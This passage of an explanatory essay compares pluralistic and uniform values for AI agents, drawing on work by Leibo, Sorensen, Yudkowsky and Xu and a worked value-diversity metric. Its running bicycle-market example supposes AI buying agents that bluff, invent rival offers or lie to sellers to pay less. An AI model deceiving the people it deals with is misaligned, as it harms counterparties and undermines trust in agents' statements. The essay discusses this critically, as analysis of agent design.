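Populations without taboos never learned to avoid the poison. Populations with the extra taboo avoided it better than those with only the useful one, and they punished more reliably. Some populations with a single taboo learned to punish only violators but later went back to punishing innocent agents, which did not happen in populations with two taboos. According to the 2022 account, the second taboo helps because it gives agents more chances to learn how to enforce rules in general.

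Every justified punishment under the extra taboo still took 20 points from the group, and in the preprint the taboo raised the group's total reward only during the middle stages of training. The agents also had an easier problem than most societies. The program decided which acts were violations, so the agents had nothing to disagree about, and punishing a violator left the punisher better off. The experiment therefore shows how a population might learn to enforce a rule, but not how agents with different values might agree on one. In the bicycle market, a harmless requirement to put a reference number on every offer might help sellers get used to reporting violations, but once they had learned, it would only add work.

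### Different norms in different places

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should not have the same values everywhere. They reject the assumption that rational people would all arrive at one morality given enough time and information, and prefer to treat moral disagreement as permanent. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, they compare society to a patchwork quilt. The patches are communities with their own norms, and the stitches are the conventions and institutions that let those communities live together. For example, people can accept a court's ruling without agreeing with it, because they respect the procedure, fear the state or benefit from the system.

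On this view, an AI system should behave appropriately for its setting. An assistant for comedy writers can risk a mildly offensive joke that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant, and a system designed to suit both settings at once will be bland. Leibo and colleagues propose four principles:

- Contextual grounding means giving an AI system information about where it is and whom it is dealing with.
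- Community customization lets communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation means that systems keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- Polycentric governance divides authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

Under these principles, an agent could bluff at a flea market where everyone haggles and state its true limit in a market that requires disclosure. Norms would vary between markets, but sellers in each would know what to expect. This works well if the markets are separate, but less well when agents from several communities meet in one market, because someone still has to decide whose norm applies. Leibo and colleagues recognize that communities often make demands on outsiders, and they rely on courts, negotiation and habits of compromise to manage the conflicts.

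An agent that fits in with a group can also adopt the group's bad behavior. The 2024 paper acknowledges that people once considered slavery appropriate. If every buyer in a market lied about having rival offers, a perfectly adapted agent would lie too. As a safeguard, the 2025 paper suggests that the company providing the underlying model keep fundamental safety guardrails in place while others customize the rest. Honesty about facts could be one of these guardrails. But somebody would then still have to choose at least a few values for every community.

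### One model that serves many values

Another approach builds diversity into a single model. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic, meaning able to represent different values and perspectives. The question of whether a buyer may understate its limit can illustrate them:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, including the case for bluffing and the case against it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable.
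- A steerable model answers from whatever perspective it is told to adopt, such as that of a strict religious tradition.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of people approve of bluffing, so does the model, 60% of the time.

Overton pluralism is useful for advice, because an owner could read the arguments before deciding how her agent should bargain. But the agent must eventually state one limit, and it can't both bluff and refuse to bluff in the same sale. Distributional pluralism suits simulations of public opinion, but an agent that bluffed in a random 60% of sales would be unpredictable to both its owner and sellers. Sorensen and colleagues advise against this randomness where a model's behavior needs tight control.

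Steerable pluralism fits the market best, because each owner could choose how honest her agent should be. But owners may notice that lying agents pay 65 while candid ones pay 80. If they all switch to lying agents, the diversity this choice was meant to protect will disappear. Sorensen and colleagues want models to be steerable only within an acceptable range, but they admit that deciding what is acceptable may be subjective or arbitrary.

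It can also be hard to tell whether steering has worked. *Whose Alignment?*, a 2026 paper on models that make decisions for organizations, reports that in one domain, models made similarly accurate decisions despite very different scores for following an organization's decision process. Similarly, it can be hard to infer an agent's values from the price it pays. A buyer that pays 70 may be a bluffing agent with a limit of 100 or a candid one with a limit of 80.

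A thousand copies of one model could all behave alike and still show their users a wide range of moral views, if the model is trained to present several perspectives by itself. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do this. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, instead combined a general model with several others, each specific to one community.

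### The case for one set of values

The opposing proposal is to give every agent the same carefully tested values. In its most ambitious version, these would be values that all of humanity could endorse. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested aiming for what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and were more the people we wished to be. Leibo and colleagues doubt that people would converge in this way, because many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think.

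A more practical version of the argument for shared standards doesn't depend on people ever agreeing about morality. A developer who thinks that morality has no single right answer may still want all agents to tell the truth. Agents that follow the same standard are easier to test and can rely on each other's statements, and a dishonest owner can't choose a more lenient setting.

Leibo and colleagues' political objections do apply to the case for uniformity. Any decision about a shared AI system favors some groups over others, and the losers may resist it or withdraw their trust. Leibo and colleagues also think a single standard may amount to one group imposing its values on the rest. Defenders of uniformity can reply that this is a reason to keep the common values few and widely acceptable. That brings the two sides closer than they first appear, since Leibo and colleagues also allow some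 guardrails for everyone.

In the bicycle market, uniform candor would give sellers no reason to refuse sales, but it could also give every agent the same flaw. Suppose that every agent must state its true limit when asked, and that the developer tested the agents only with sellers who split the difference. A seller who asks for the limit and then demands 99 would leave each candid buyer with a gain of 1 instead of 20. A bluffing agent would claim a limit of 80, pay 79 and gain 21.

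The remedy could be a better rule for all agents rather than a mixture of honest and dishonest ones. For example, they could all be free to keep the limit private but never state a falsehood. Agents that share this rule could still differ in how hard they bargain or how much they care about pollution or factory workers' conditions, and those differences could even make moral trades possible. However, a developer controls only its own agents. If a competitor's lying agent enters a market where sellers believe everything they hear, it will gain 35 per sale until someone catches it, so uniform values do not remove the need for enforcement.

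### Measuring how much agents differ

Designers who want values to vary need a way to check that they do. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, measured the value diversity of groups of language-model agents. They told each agent to answer as a typical member of a particular culture, then gave it 223 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. For two agents whose answers to question k are xₖ and yₖ, the difference between them is

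√(Σ(xₖ − yₖ)²) ÷ √(ΣΔₖ²),

where Δₖ is the largest possible gap between two answers to that question. The result is 0 if the agents agree on everything and 1 if they are as far apart as possible on every question. The diversity score is the average over all pairs of agents, multiplied by 100.

The three buyers can serve as an example. Suppose they rate two practices from 1 (never acceptable) to 4 (always acceptable).

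| Buyer | Understating its limit | Inventing a rival offer |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1 | 1 |
| Bluffing | 4 | 1 |
| Lying | 4 | 4 |

The largest possible gap on each question is 3, so the bottom of the formula is √(9 + 9), or 4.24. The candid and bluffing agents differ by 3 on one question and agree on the other, which gives 3 ÷ 4.24, or 0.71. The bluffing and lying agents also differ by 0.71. The candid and lying agents are at opposite ends of both scales, so their difference is 1. The three differences average 0.80, which gives a diversity score of 80.

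Xu and colleagues calculated this score for 18 models. In each test, five copies of one model represented Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The most common human answers in those countries gave a score of 44.1. The highest-scoring model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.1.

More capable models were not generally more diverse. GPT-5.4 scored 25.1, below the older GPT-5 mini at 31.4. Scores in the Llama family fell from 35.0 for version 3.1 to 23.6 for Llama 4 Scout. Qwen was the only one of the six families whose newest model was its most diverse. Release dates are only a rough guide to capability, though, because the newest model tested in a family was not always its strongest. The best of all 1.89 million ways to assign the 18 models to the five countries scored only 1.65 points more than the best single model. When agents saw each other's answers before responding again, every group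 tested became less diverse, by an average of 1.27 points.

A high score isn't good in itself, because the formula counts a gap between honesty and fraud the same as any other gap of that size. If a second bluffing agent replaces the lying one in the bicycle market, the score falls from 80 to 47, even though the market has become more honest.

Some of the measured diversity is also noise. When Xu and colleagues gave all five agents the same model and the same country, the diversity scores still ranged from 4.6 to 15.2, because a model's answers are partly random. Diverse agents may also misrepresent the people they stand for. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest diversity score, but its answers matched those of real people relatively poorly. Across the 18 models, diversity and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.12). The human benchmark is itself incomplete, because it uses one typical answer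 per country and leaves out the kind of variation within countries that Falk's survey found.

Xu and colleagues also had agents vote on which public projects to fund. Groups with high diversity scores spread their votes across more kinds of project than groups with low scores. However, the groups represented different countries, so diversity may not have caused the difference. Funding more kinds of project also isn't necessarily a better use of public money.

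A designer would learn more from a separate disagreement score for each question than from a single total. In the bicycle market, the score should be zero for whether to invent rival offers, since any disagreement means that at least one agent finds fraud acceptable to some degree. Agents could safely differ on whether to understate their limits if sellers expect haggling. A score of zero would not be enough by itself, because three agents that all invent offers would also score zero.
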